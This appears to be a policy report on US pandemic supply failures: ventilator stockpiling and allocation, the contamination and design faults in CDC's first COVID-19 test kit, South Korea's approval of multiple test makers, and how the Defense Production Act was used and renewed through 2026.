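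In early 2020, ASPR divided most supplies among states by population. This suits masks, which every hospital needs, but it would have put many ventilators in places with few patients. FEMA held ventilators back and sent them where the outbreak was worst. New York, with about 6% of the country's population, received 4,000 of the first 7,000. States could apply at any time, but a FEMA official said they should not expect ventilators unless patients were at risk of dying within 72 hours without them.

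Many states received far fewer ventilators than they had requested. Illinois asked for 4,000 and got 450, New Jersey asked for 2,300 and got 300, and Virginia asked for 350 and had received none by 1 April. Connecticut's governor complained that FEMA had redirected machines his state was about to receive. Louisiana sought 14,000 from the federal government and private companies and had 442, according to Medical Xpress' *States demand ventilators feds ration* (2020).

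These complaints do not prove that FEMA divided the ventilators badly. Louisiana alone was looking for almost as many as the stockpile had owned for the whole country, and states had good reason to ask for the most they might need. But FEMA's rule left very little room for error. If a ventilator arrived with a dead battery, the hospital might have had only hours to find another.

States also did not know what was available, because stockpile officials kept quantities secret for security reasons. Officials in one jurisdiction told GAO they had requested an item and then discovered that they had asked for the entire national stock. Deliveries arrived without paperwork or in quantities that did not match the emails announcing them.

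When FEMA took over in March, states had to learn a new process. Inside HHS, the unfinished transfer of the stockpile from CDC to ASPR slowed the work further. Stockpile staff switched between two agencies' computer systems and took time out of the response to explain to ASPR colleagues how they allocated supplies. ASPR staff told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had never seen a plan for the transfer.

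GAO found that the main guide to requesting and receiving supplies dated from 2014, so it still named CDC as the agency in charge. GAO surveyed all 62 states, cities and territories that receive federal preparedness funding. In 24% of them, officials had not known whom to contact for supplies during COVID-19, and this rose to 38% during the 2022 mpox outbreak. One respondent listed six email addresses for orders. Officials were generally better informed about their mpox deliveries, so HHS had improved delivery more than the request process.

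### What HHS has corrected

ASPR says that a contractor now services every ventilator in the stockpile once a year, twice as often as manufacturers recommend. Yearly servicing finds faults sooner, but it makes the stock more sensitive to a lapse in the contract, since a five-month gap would leave 42% of the machines overdue. It also depends on continued funding. A *Federal contract receipt* shows about $210 million for Agiliti to maintain and store ventilators and powered respirators from August 2023 to 27 August 2026. That is $70 million a year, more than twice the price of all 10,000 Philips machines. A good test of whether ASPR has corrected the fault of 2019 is whether another contract took effect on 28 August 2026.

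Another problem with long storage is that the manufacturer may leave the business. Medtronic announced in *Ventilator Business Changes* (2024) that it would stop making ventilators, though it promised to honour its service contracts. One of the stockpile's three models in 2020 was made by Covidien, which Medtronic acquired in 2015.

Distribution has only partly improved. In 2022 stockpile staff began recording a contact at the delivery site as well as the requester's contact, because tracking details often had not reached the warehouse. HHS set up an office to work with states and tribes, but by January 2024 HHS had filled fewer than half of the office's vacancies. ASPR posted a short guide to requests online in 2023 and planned to replace the 2014 guide in 2024. GAO warned that the new guide would also go out of date unless ASPR had a procedure for revising it. GAO recommended such a procedure,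 a clear written division of roles, and a study of the difficulties tribes face in receiving supplies, and HHS agreed to all three.

### Checks that would have exposed the faults earlier

HHS could have foreseen the first month of the maintenance gap from the old contract's end date, because the gap began before anyone had filed a protest. It could have awarded the new contract at least six months before the old one ended, or extended the old one until the new company had started work.

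Dead batteries and missing hoses only show up when someone unpacks the machines and uses them. If one machine in ten is faulty, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of containing no faulty machine. HHS could therefore have sent 30 ventilators to ordinary hospitals each year and asked staff to run them on a test lung, first on mains power and then on battery. This would also have shown whether the staff knew how to operate them.

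BARDA should have checked on the Newport project in May 2012, when Covidien bought the company. It could have withheld further payment until the new owner committed staff and a delivery date, and funded a second developer if the owner refused. HHS could have ordered the first 100 Philips machines for delivery in autumn 2019. The factory would then have completed its trial runs before the pandemic, or HHS would have learned months earlier that the factory could not complete them.

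The cheapest check is a yearly message to all 62 health departments asking whom they would contact for supplies and where a truck should deliver them. HHS should also send this message whenever a different agency takes charge.

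## Producing a diagnostic test under pressure: the first CDC kit

A government can stockpile masks and ventilators years before a pandemic, but not a test for an unknown virus. It can only keep ready what it needs to produce one quickly, which includes an experienced laboratory, written procedures, a factory and a backup supplier. In January 2020 CDC gave the work to a small research laboratory that had no written procedures for making test kits, and the country had no backup supplier ready.

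### How an RT-PCR test works

An RT-PCR test copies a virus's genetic material until there is enough of it to detect. The letters stand for reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction. A machine takes the patient's sample through four steps, with the times and temperatures that Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, give for the CDC kit:

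1. An enzyme makes a DNA copy of any viral RNA in the sample (15 minutes at 50°C). The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, and the later steps work only on DNA.
2. Heat separates the DNA into single strands (3 seconds at 95°C).
3. The mixture cools to 55°C for 30 seconds, and primers attach to the strands. Primers are short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of one chosen stretch of the virus's genes. A second enzyme, the polymerase, starts at the primers and copies the stretch between them.
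4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 45 times.

Each round roughly doubles the number of copies:

copies after n rounds ≈ copies at the start × 2^n

A single molecule becomes about a billion after 30 rounds and a trillion after 40. The mixture also contains a probe, which makes the copies visible. The probe is another short piece of DNA that attaches between the primers, and it carries a dye and a second molecule that keeps the dye dark. When the polymerase copies the stretch, it breaks the probe apart and the dye glows. If the glow crosses a set threshold before round 40, the laboratory counts that stretch as present.

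CDC's kit had three sets of primers and probes, called N1, N2 and N3, each targeting a different stretch of one viral gene. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 also matched related coronaviruses, so that the test would still work if the new virus mutated elsewhere in the gene. If only one or two sets gave a positive signal, the result was inconclusive and the laboratory had to repeat the test.

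Before using a kit on patients, a laboratory runs it on a positive control, which contains the target genes and must glow, and a negative control, usually purified water, which must stay dark. If the water glows, something in the kit is producing the signal, and a positive result from a patient could have the same cause. The test copies genetic material so many times that a trace of stray material is enough to make the water glow. A person could have caused the contamination by walking through an area with positive control material and then into one with test ingredients, according to the HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020), a report on the failed kit by two of the health department's lawyers.

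### From the genome to the first shipment

On 7 January CDC asked the head of its respiratory virus laboratory to plan a test. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the laboratory had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. CDC's influenza laboratory produced a test every year and had staff who knew how to manufacture one. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza group, and got about 13, some part-time.

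China published the virus's genome on 10 January according to the inspector general, or 12 January according to Lee and colleagues. CDC had no samples of the virus, so its scientists needed synthetic copies of the virus's genes, called templates, to check that their test design worked. Outside companies would have needed 10 days to make them according to the lawyers, or at least two weeks according to the inspector general. The scientists turned instead to CDC's core laboratory, which was already making the test's primers and probes. The laboratory normally avoided making templates at the same time because of the risk of contamination. It refused at first, then agreed, and made the first templates on 14 and 15 January using separate machines and rooms.

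According to BuzzFeed News, which published the lawyers' interview notes in December 2021, CDC had also made both materials in one place for its 2012 test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, and contamination spoiled the first version of that test too.

Three CDC laboratories then produced the final kits in less than two weeks:

- **22 to 27 January:** the respiratory virus laboratory ordered the primers and probes, and the core laboratory made them in bulk.
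- **28 January:** the respiratory virus laboratory received the bulk material to process and check.
- **29 and 30 January:** a packaging laboratory dried the primers and probes into vials, and did the same with the positive controls a day later in a different room.
- **1 February:** the packaging laboratory assembled the kits and learned that they would leave for the distribution centre the next day, before the final quality checks.
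- **4 and 5 February:** FDA authorized the kit, and the distribution centre began sending it to public health laboratories.

The first release was 400 kits, each with enough material for 800 people, according to BuzzFeed News, or enough in principle to test 320,000. But by about 8 February laboratories were reporting that water tested positive. N3 failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried it, and a few also had trouble with N1. By the end of the following week only nine state or city laboratories had a working test.

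CDC's own version of the test, which it used on samples sent to Atlanta, kept working. The lawyers found no patient who received a wrong result because of the faulty kits, so the check with water had worked as intended.

On 26 February CDC told laboratories they could use their existing kits without N3. It also paid private companies to fill new vials and later to make the ingredients, and by 28 February it had sent out an improved kit. Much of the repair was therefore a change in the instructions, since many laboratories had held usable N1 and N2 for nearly three weeks. Officials could not be sure of that, however, while they suspected contamination.

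### What was wrong with N1 and N3

Lee and colleagues, all CDC scientists, published their investigation in PLOS ONE in December 2021. They ran the test on wells that contained only water, using ingredients from three sources, and counted the false positives.

| Source of the ingredients | N1 | N3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC's early trial material | 0% | 0.5–2% |
| First batch of kits | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial supplier | not tested | 0.5–2% |

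Contamination caused the false positives in N1. The team sequenced them and found that about a third of the fragments matched the virus except for four single-letter changes. A synthetic template that CDC made at around the same time has those changes, but the kit's positive control does not.

The team found no stray viral sequence in N3 and concluded that its design was at fault. One end of the N3 probe could stick to one end of an N3 primer. The polymerase then copied the joined pieces, broke up the probe and released the dye even when no virus was present. This happened with ingredients from all three sources.

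The 97% figure probably exaggerates what laboratories saw in February 2020. The team ran 88 wells of water with kit material about one month old and 372 with material about 21 months old, and false positives became more common as the material aged. If the figure combines both groups, four-fifths of the wells behind it held the older material. The team could not say what else made the rate vary so much. BuzzFeed News reported that other companies used N3 successfully in authorized tests for the rest of the pandemic. A flaw that shows up only in some batches could explain both their success and why CDC's first trials with fresh ingredients looked good.

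In June 2020, the lawyers had instead concluded that contamination had probably spoiled N3. They relied mostly on interviews with nine CDC employees and contractors and two FDA scientists. The later study is stronger on this point because it examined the molecules themselves.

### Which laboratory contaminated the kit

The lawyers thought the respiratory virus laboratory was the likely source of the contamination. They blamed no scientist or official by name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC's early coronavirus test kits were likely contaminated, federal review confirms* (2020). Water had begun to test positive only after that laboratory handled the bulk ingredients, and the laboratory had already used positive control material several times. Bulk material from the core laboratory was clean when CDC retested it in February. Lee and colleagues also placed the contamination in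 the respiratory virus laboratory, where the template was present during the checks.

ProPublica reported that Stephen Lindstrom, who led that laboratory, insisted that the contamination had happened at the core laboratory and that the design was sound. BuzzFeed News found some support for the first claim. Three days after the lawyers published their summary, a laboratory official wrote to CDC's leaders that the contaminant carried the genetic signature of the core laboratory's templates. CDC had also deep-cleaned two of the core laboratory's rooms on 16 and 17 February, and N1 was working properly by the end of the month.

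Neither fact settles where the contamination happened. The core laboratory made the template and then delivered it to the respiratory virus laboratory, so the signature is consistent with contamination in either one. A stray trace in one batch might not recur in the next, with or without a deep clean. The CDC study is also not neutral, because Jan Pohl, who headed the core laboratory, co-wrote it. In BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*, Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine expert at the University of Washington, doubted that chemical analysis could ever show where N1 was contaminated. The best available evidence is the clean retest of the core laboratory's material, which weakly suggests that the contamination happened in the respiratory virus laboratory.

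The kit's N1 component caused problems in a few laboratories, and its N3 component failed in 36. CDC shipped the kit without catching either fault.

### Why CDC did not catch the faults

The inspector general's auditors, who examined CDC's controls rather than the kit's chemistry, found that staff had used about four versions of the quality control procedure: one for the trial batch, another in the application to FDA, a third to get approval for testing inside CDC, and a fourth in the instructions to public health laboratories. The scientists kept their documents in two computer systems that did not work together, and could not tell drafts and obsolete versions from current ones. CDC acknowledged that using the wrong procedure was one reason it missed the faults.

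It was also nobody's job to stop a bad kit. The lead scientist managed the project, took part in every stage, and later had to find out what had gone wrong. His plan had no milestones that managers could use to measure progress. CDC set up a laboratory task force, but it only passed progress reports to the agency's leaders, who pressed for speed.

ProPublica's reporting suggests that a better procedure might not have been enough. According to CDC laboratory records, plain water had tested positive in one of the staff's checks before Lindstrom released the kits. If so, the laboratory already had evidence of a problem, and the person who decided to ship the kits was the one under the most pressure to do so.

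### Why one faulty kit held back the whole country

A faulty first batch is an ordinary risk when scientists design a test in a few weeks. CDC's did so much damage because American laboratories had no other test they were allowed to use. University and hospital laboratories can develop tests for use on their own premises, and many had started in January. But they needed an emergency use authorization from FDA, and BuzzFeed News reported that the validation paperwork, 240 pages of patient testing data, deterred the smaller ones. The data was also hard to collect, because by 4 February the country had reported only 15 tests. "We should have been permitted to do testing in January," said Baird, whose university had a test ready within a week of the genome's publication.

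Large manufacturers could have handled the paperwork, but they had lost money on Ebola and Zika tests that nobody bought, and federal leaders did little to encourage them.

A German test was also available. The World Health Organization published its design in mid-January, and dozens of countries adopted it. According to *Lessons from COVID-19 on the role of the state and the market*, the Berlin company TIB Molbiol had designed a kit based on other coronaviruses before China released the genome, and soon took the first steps towards mass production. CDC's scientists expected their own test to perform better, as their MERS test had. The inspector general adds that CDC and the German researchers were working at the same time and that US approval rules also influenced the choice. Those are reasons to develop an American test, but they do not explain why CDC never validated the German one as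 a backup.

Because tests were so scarce, CDC limited them in February to people with symptoms who had travelled from China. On 29 February, FDA let other laboratories use their own tests, and Washington state announced an outbreak in a Kirkland nursing home, which doctors had found with tests other than CDC's. At least 43 residents eventually died. Earlier testing might have revealed the outbreak sooner, though Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories told BuzzFeed News that the kit's failure certainly did not cause the initial spread.

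An FDA official defended the rules by arguing that without them, poor tests would have flooded the country and given doctors wrong results. The concern was reasonable, since even CDC had produced a kit that gave positive results for water. But FDA could have checked tests without months of waiting for authorization, as South Korea did by letting many suppliers apply and testing each product against a trusted one.

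### South Korea's approval of several manufacturers

South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February 2020, the same day FDA authorized CDC's kit. It approved a second on 12 February, while CDC was answering reporters' questions about its faulty kit.

South Korea had learned from a 2015 MERS outbreak that sickened 186 people. With no approved test, private laboratories had to use products meant only for research. The government then created an emergency approval procedure and began regular consultations with private experts. When officials first used the procedure, for Zika in 2016, private laboratories needed about 60 days to start testing. For COVID-19 they needed 10 days, according to Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*.

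After the second case, on 24 January, South Korea's disease control agency gave its own test method to regional government laboratories, which could then test up to 2,000 people a day. On 28 January it invited manufacturers to apply for approval, and the next day it published the method for them to build on. Officials had also called about 20 companies to a meeting, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020). The agency and the national society for laboratory medicine compared each kit with the agency's own test and put forward only those that did at least as well. Meanwhile, they trained hospitals and other medical institutions and checked them with a proficiency test. Testing began at 47 institutions on 7 February, and national capacity rose to 20,000 a day. Eleven days later, a case revealed a large outbreak in the city of Daegu.

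By 28 March Korean laboratories had tested 369,530 people, an average of at most about 7,400 a day since 7 February. BuzzFeed News' figure of 15,000 tests a day by mid-February is therefore probably a measure of capacity rather than tests done, or comes from a later date. Test kits were plentiful. *New Structural Economic Analysis of Anti-COVID-19 Pandemic Model of BEST Region*, a secondary source, puts output at 15,000 kits a week, enough for more than 400,000 tests. At 20,000 tests a day, laboratories could run 140,000 a week, so the kit supply was almost three times what they could use.

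The government took a risk with quality, because it approved the kits without clinical validation. Later checks mostly bore it out:

- Chung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of real-time RT-PCR for detection of SARS-CoV-2*, compared all five kits approved by 13 March with the agency's own test. Each kit agreed on at least 98.2% of 55 positive samples and on all 50 negative ones.
- Hur, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2*, tested four kits at a Seoul hospital. The kits found between 75% and 100% of the positive samples, and none mistook another respiratory virus for the new one.

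The first team worked for the agency that had helped approve the kits. The second was independent, but its positive samples came from only two patients, and the kits disagreed mainly on samples with very little virus.

South Korea had only two approved manufacturers until 27 February. *Nationwide External Quality Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Molecular Testing, South Korea* shows that 105 of 118 laboratories relied on those two companies, 67 of them on the first. If that company's kit had failed as CDC's did, more than half the laboratories would have had to switch, but another approved kit would have been available.

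The United States could not have copied all of this in January 2020. The Korean procedure already existed, and three of the five approved companies had received government funding since the MERS outbreak, according to *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies*. Park and colleagues, who work for the agency, concede that the expansion would have taken much longer if South Korea had needed to import its tests.

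### What changed afterwards

CDC was more careful with its next test, which looks for influenza and the coronavirus together. Lee and colleagues report that experts from outside the design team reviewed it and three public health laboratories tried it before CDC settled the design. But CDC's managers found fault with how the respiratory virus laboratory had handled materials for a combined test, and on 15 October 2020 they closed the laboratory. They announced a closure of two to four weeks, but ProPublica found that the laboratory still was not running tests more than two months later.

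The inspector general recommended that CDC write procedures for developing kits, plan staff and space in advance, and adopt a single system for controlling documents. CDC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. In December 2021 it did introduce a plan for laboratory quality, and in July 2022 it introduced guidelines for running laboratories in an emergency. In October 2023 it was still working on its electronic quality system.

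These reforms make a faulty CDC kit less likely but don't provide a replacement if one fails. Baird suggested keeping a major test manufacturer on standby. CDC had private companies supplying clean ingredients about three weeks after the first complaints, so a contract signed in advance could have brought them in much sooner.

South Korea did not repeat its expansion for mpox. It kept testing in government laboratories because officials expected demand to rise slowly and saw no reason to rely on unlicensed products. Whether to bring in private laboratories depends on how fast demand is expected to grow, and Park and colleagues advise deciding before the tests are needed.

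### A procedure for the next new test

Laboratories that make primers and probes should not also make or handle positive material. In January 2020, buying templates from an outside supplier would have taken 10 to 14 days. Even 14 days is less than the 23 days CDC lost between its first shipment and the improved kit, and keeping a supplier on retainer could shorten the wait. Separation would have protected N1 from contamination, but it would not have fixed N3 if Lee and colleagues are right that its design was flawed.

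Independent validation would have caught N3. Suppose CDC had first sent kits to three of the 48 laboratories, chosen at random. N3 failed in 36, so the chance that all three would have missed the fault is:

(12/48) × (11/47) × (10/46) ≈ 1.3%

The trial would have taken a few days, judging by how quickly the complaints arrived in February. The FDA would have to agree to such trials in advance, because the distribution centre may not release kits before authorization. The FDA could also agree in advance to let laboratories drop a failed component if the others are sufficient, a permission that took 18 days from the first reports in 2020. Someone other than the kit's designer should decide whether to ship it.

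The remaining safeguard is a second supplier that has passed the same checks before the first kit leaves the warehouse. If one batch in four fails and the failures are independent, both suppliers fail only once in 16 times. The failures are independent only if the suppliers use different designs as well as different factories. CDC's commercial supplier made the N3 component to the same design as CDC, and some of its wells containing only water also gave false positive signals. The tests from the first two Korean companies both targeted genes that CDC's kit did not use. The same precaution makes sense for any diagnostic tool that has to work in an emergency, including tools for investigating an AI incident.

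The contract has to pay the second supplier to be ready even if nobody buys its tests. Manufacturers had lost money on Ebola and Zika tests, so they had little reason to start work in January 2020 on the chance that CDC's kit would fail.

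## Ordering factories to produce: the Defense Production Act

When no supplier has agreed to a contract before an emergency, the US government's main tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from industry. Congress has since widened the law's definition of national defense enough to include a pandemic. According to GAO, the definition now covers emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and natural or human-caused disasters that don't involve an armed attack.

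### What each part of the law allows

Title I covers priorities and allocation. An agency can put a priority rating on a contract. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must then fill the rated order before any unrated one. The president has delegated this power by sector, and HHS holds it for health resources. A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to charge less.

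Allocation orders go further by letting an agency make a company hold capacity free for a rated order that has not yet arrived, divert materials, services or facilities from one use to another, or limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. In April 2020, FEMA used this power to stop exports of N95 respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval. Because Title I covers services as well as goods, the act also comes up in plans for priority access to AI companies' computers.

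Title III pays for new production through loans, loan guarantees, direct purchases and purchase commitments. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a certain amount, which lets a company build a factory without fearing that demand will vanish before it opens. Before making a purchase commitment, the president generally must find that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply the product in time without help. The Defense Department usually pays for Title III projects through technology investment agreements, which are similar to grants.

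Title VII lets competing companies join a voluntary agreement to prepare for an emergency, with limited protection from antitrust law. Without that protection, distributors who shared sales figures and divided up deliveries could face charges of running a cartel. The title also protects suppliers from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delayed to fill a rated order, and it allows the government to keep a reserve of executives who can take government posts in an emergency.

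Title VII lets the government collect information from industry, which could have given officials the production figures they lacked when they planned the mask stockpile. The Commerce Department used this power in 2011 to study how much health care depended on foreign suppliers. In June 2020, its officials told GAO that this was still the only assessment of health and medical resources they had done.

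### One rated order on its way down a supply chain

Suppose HHS orders 1,000 ventilators from a factory that makes 100 a week and already has hospital orders for 800. The wait depends on the queue and the speed of the factory:

weeks until the last delivery = (units ahead in the queue + units ordered) ÷ units made per week

As an ordinary customer, HHS would receive its last ventilator after (800 + 1,000) ÷ 100 = 18 weeks. If HHS instead places a rated order for delivery as soon as possible, the factory fills that order first and HHS has its last ventilator after 10 weeks. The hospitals, which would have had all their machines by week 8, now wait until week 18. The factory makes 1,800 ventilators in those 18 weeks either way.

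The rating also passes down the supply chain, because the factory must put it on its own orders for parts. Suppose the factory has the staff and floor space to make 150 ventilators a week but receives only 100 valves, while its valve supplier makes 200 a week and sells the other 100 elsewhere. The rating entitles the factory to 150 valves. The country gains 50 ventilators a week if the extra 50 valves would have gone to makers of industrial compressors, but it gains none if they would have gone to another ventilator manufacturer.

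When every ventilator manufacturer has a rated order of the same rank, the ratings give none of them priority over the others. The valve supplier fills their orders by delivery date, and the ratings don't raise its output above 200 valves.

A rating also doesn't cover everything a factory needs. Title I excludes employment contracts, so a factory can't use a rating to hire technicians away from another company. A rating also has no legal force over suppliers in other countries. A hospital ventilator has hundreds of parts, and a single missing part can stop production.

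Title III could change the result by raising output. Suppose HHS pays for a second production line that doubles the factory's output after five weeks. The factory makes 500 ventilators in those five weeks and 200 a week from then on. HHS gets its 1,000 ventilators midway through week 8, and the hospitals get theirs midway through week 12 instead of at the end of week 18. In practice, though, the second line may take five months or more to start producing.

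### The ventilator contracts of April 2020

On 8 April 2020, HHS announced its first rated contract for ventilators, with the car manufacturer General Motors (GM). Contracts with Philips and five other manufacturers followed.

| Supplier | Ventilators | Contract value | Price per ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 30,000 | $489.4 million | $16,313 |
| Philips | 43,000 | $646.7 million | $15,040 |
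| Five other manufacturers | 31,416 | $533.2 million | $16,972 |
| All seven | 104,416 | $1,669.3 million | $15,987 |

In 2019, Philips had agreed to supply the stockpile with simpler ventilators for $3,280 each. At that price, 43,000 machines would have cost $141 million, about $506 million less than the new contract. This is probably how House Democrats arrived at their claim that HHS overpaid by $500 million.

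The comparison is a little unfair to HHS, because Philips was not yet mass-producing the cheaper model, and in April 2020 it was worth paying extra for a machine already in production. The $506 million figure is also based on HHS taking all 43,000 machines. Still, Philips already made hospital ventilators, and it charged only 8% less than a car company that had to set up a new production line, so HHS seems to have had very little bargaining power.

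Under the contracts, GM was to deliver 6,132 ventilators by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. Philips was to deliver 2,500 by the end of May and all 43,000 by the end of December. The number of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals first peaked in mid-April, about a week after the GM announcement, so doctors had to treat first-wave patients with existing machines. The new ones were useful mainly as insurance against later waves, such as the one that peaked in January 2021, soon after the last Philips machines were due.

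The Philips schedule also could not have been met just by using a rating to put HHS first. At the company's early 2020 rate of about 1,000 ventilators a week, 43,000 would have taken 43 weeks, until February 2021, even if Philips had sold none to anyone else. It also had to expand production to meet the December date.

Earlier orders would have helped, though perhaps less than the contract dates suggest. GM's first delivery was due 54 days after the contract was announced. If HHS had signed on 31 January, when it declared the public health emergency, the first delivery would have been due on 25 March, three weeks before the peak. But GM and its partner Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer, had announced their joint project on 20 March, 19 days before the contract. The lead time from that date was at least 73 days, so a project started on 31 January would have produced its first machines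 on 13 April, around the peak.

The seven suppliers in the table account for 58% of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that suppliers had delivered nearly all of these by September 2020. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the Philips schedule, which ran until December, so it does not prove that HHS received every machine it ordered in April.

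Hospitals also couldn't have used all 181,000 ventilators, more than three times the number of additional patients they could safely have ventilated. Officials had an excuse, because nobody in April knew how bad the year would be. Even so, the act they used to order ventilators couldn't supply the respiratory therapists needed to run them.

### Respirators and the money for new capacity

Agencies also used rated orders for N95 respirators. By September 2020 they had ordered about 166.5 million this way, and officials said suppliers had delivered nearly all of these too. That is about 26 million a month from mid-March, or about 9% of the 292 million a month that planners had estimated before the pandemic would be needed. Hospitals and states bought most of the rest themselves, where they could find it.

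The totals were much larger by September 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counts 73 rated contracts and orders, 60 production projects and other actions, and one voluntary agreement. The rated orders gave priority to more than 800 million N95s, so agencies ordered roughly four-fifths of these after September 2020. The voluntary agreement produced a plan to help coordinate the distribution of protective equipment.

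Federal money also raised N95 production capacity by more than 50 million a month, or about 40% of routine American output. That would have closed 30% of the monthly shortfall used earlier to size a stockpile. A rating alone cannot add capacity like this. The new capacity will only help in the next pandemic if somebody maintains the machines until then.

In March 2020, Congress gave the Defense Department $1 billion for DPA purchases in response to COVID-19. The department planned to spend about $213 million of it on medical supplies, $687 million on defense companies that the pandemic had put in financial trouble, and $100 million on a loan programme. HHS committed more to medical supplies, about $8.4 billion to buy them and refill the stockpile, with some of it for new production. In 2021 Congress added $10 billion for medical supplies under the act.

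### How much the law itself added

The best evidence for the act comes from companies that worked under it, which generally told GAO that it gave them timely access to raw materials and supplies and helped them expand faster than they could have alone. GAO had written answers from six vaccine manufacturers and interviews with six other companies, a small sample that it warns against generalising from. All of the companies had also benefited from the act, since a rating gets them parts ahead of competitors and an expansion award pays for their equipment. Their answers are still plausible, because a rating can move scarce materials from less urgent uses to more urgent ones.

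The GM case is more ambiguous. On 27 March 2020 President Trump ordered HHS to use the act to make GM accept ventilator contracts, but the company had already been working with Ventec for a week, so the order did not start the project. The rating may have helped GM get parts, and the $489.4 million certainly helped, but HHS could have offered the money under an ordinary contract.

The same doubt applies to many of the 60 production projects. GAO groups them as "projects and other actions" because agencies carried out some of them without using Title III. By September 2021 HHS had put about $2.9 billion from other emergency funds into domestic production. An agency with enough money can often pay for a factory without the DPA, so the total reflects what Congress spent more than what the act made possible.

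Critics object that rated orders only push other buyers back. That description is correct, and Congress evidently expected the delays when it protected suppliers from lawsuits over late deliveries. In December 2020, for example, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its medicine for thyroid eye disease. Its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had cancelled production slots for the medicine because it had to put COVID-19 vaccines first.

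Most people would probably accept a delay to an eye medicine in exchange for faster vaccines, although the patients who missed their infusions may not. The choice is harder when the displaced buyer needs the same product for the same purpose. A rated federal order could take respirators from a hospital with an outbreak and put them in a warehouse for a hospital that might have one later. This is worthwhile only if federal officials know better than the market where the respirators will do the most good. That was doubtful in spring 2020, because they knew so little about what each state and hospital held. GAO's totals do not show how often this happened, because they cover what rated orders delivered but not what other customers lost.

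The act probably helped most with vaccines, whose manufacturers needed filters, bags and chemicals that other industries also used. It helped less with respirators and ventilators in the spring of 2020, when nearly everyone waiting for them had an urgent medical need.

### What HHS could have done with the act before March 2020

HHS could have started using the Defense Production Act before the pandemic. In 2008 GAO recommended that HHS and several other departments consider placing ratings in advance on contracts for items they were likely to need in an emergency. The departments later replied that procedures for this were in place or under review. But HHS had little experience with the act when COVID-19 arrived, and it announced its first rated ventilator contract three weeks after the White House put FEMA in charge of the response.

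The September 2019 order for 10,000 cheap Philips ventilators would have been a good place to start. A priority rating with an early delivery date would have put the stockpile's machines ahead of the company's commercial models. Philips would still have needed trial runs because its production line was untested, but a rating in January 2020 would have given it a reason to begin them that month.

HHS could also have used Title VII to ask each respirator manufacturer what it made, what it could make with more shifts or machines, and which material would run out first. Officials would then have known in advance whether a rating would help. If production was limited by filter material that other industries also bought, a rating would have freed some of it. But if there were too few machines to make the material, HHS needed to start using Title III early.

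Agencies have since improved their procedures. HHS set up offices to review requests for ratings and manage the expansion of production, and the Defense Department opened a permanent office in October 2020 to support other agencies. The White House budget office began publishing data on priority ratings. These changes were a reasonable response to the confusion of 2020, when HHS could not give GAO contracts or other records for four of the actions it had announced or identified.

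HHS also agreed in November 2020 to identify how it would use the act to increase domestic production and depend less on foreign suppliers. More than a year later, GAO found that HHS had not decided on specific actions.

### Expiry, renewal and use for fuel

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In 2018 Congress extended them to 30 September 2025. It did not renew them by that date, and they lapsed in October and November. On 12 November 2025 the president signed a government funding package that also extended various expiring programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025).

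During a lapse, the government cannot place new rated orders or start new Title III projects. The rules on voluntary agreements stay in force, as does the protection from lawsuits for companies that have filled rated orders. In October 2025, officials could therefore still have brought manufacturers together, but they could not have made any of them put a government order first.

The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. Congress moved it to 11 December 2026 in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which the president signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of Division B replaces the date in section 717(a) of the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). At the end of October 2026, this extension was keeping the act's main powers in force. The DPA Modernization Act, which would replace this series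 of short extensions with a broader revision, was still a proposal.

Government funding runs out on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will choose between a large year-end package, another short extension into early 2027, or a mix of both, and says a partial shutdown is possible. The DPA's renewal may therefore depend on unrelated disputes, as it seems to have in 2025.

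Meanwhile, the administration has been using the act more widely. In June 2026 Trump invoked its provision on voluntary agreements to increase munitions production during the war with Iran, a use close to what Congress had in mind in 1950, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. On 22 October he announced that the government would use the act to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel production. The administration expects higher refinery output and lower fuel prices, but experts are sceptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

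Section 303, part of Title III, is the legal basis for the fuel spending. The law firm Akin's summary, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), says the president declared domestic petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defense and waived requirements of the section. On the day of the fuel announcement, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that DPA money was also going to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

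Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. The petroleum decision supports him. Title III's conditions are meant to limit subsidies to products the market will not supply in time, but they are a weak limit if the president can waive them. His objection has less force against rated orders, which give some orders priority over others but do not subsidise the manufacturer. Both powers expire on the same date, so a dispute over pipelines could leave HHS without the power to put a ventilator order first, which would be a pity.

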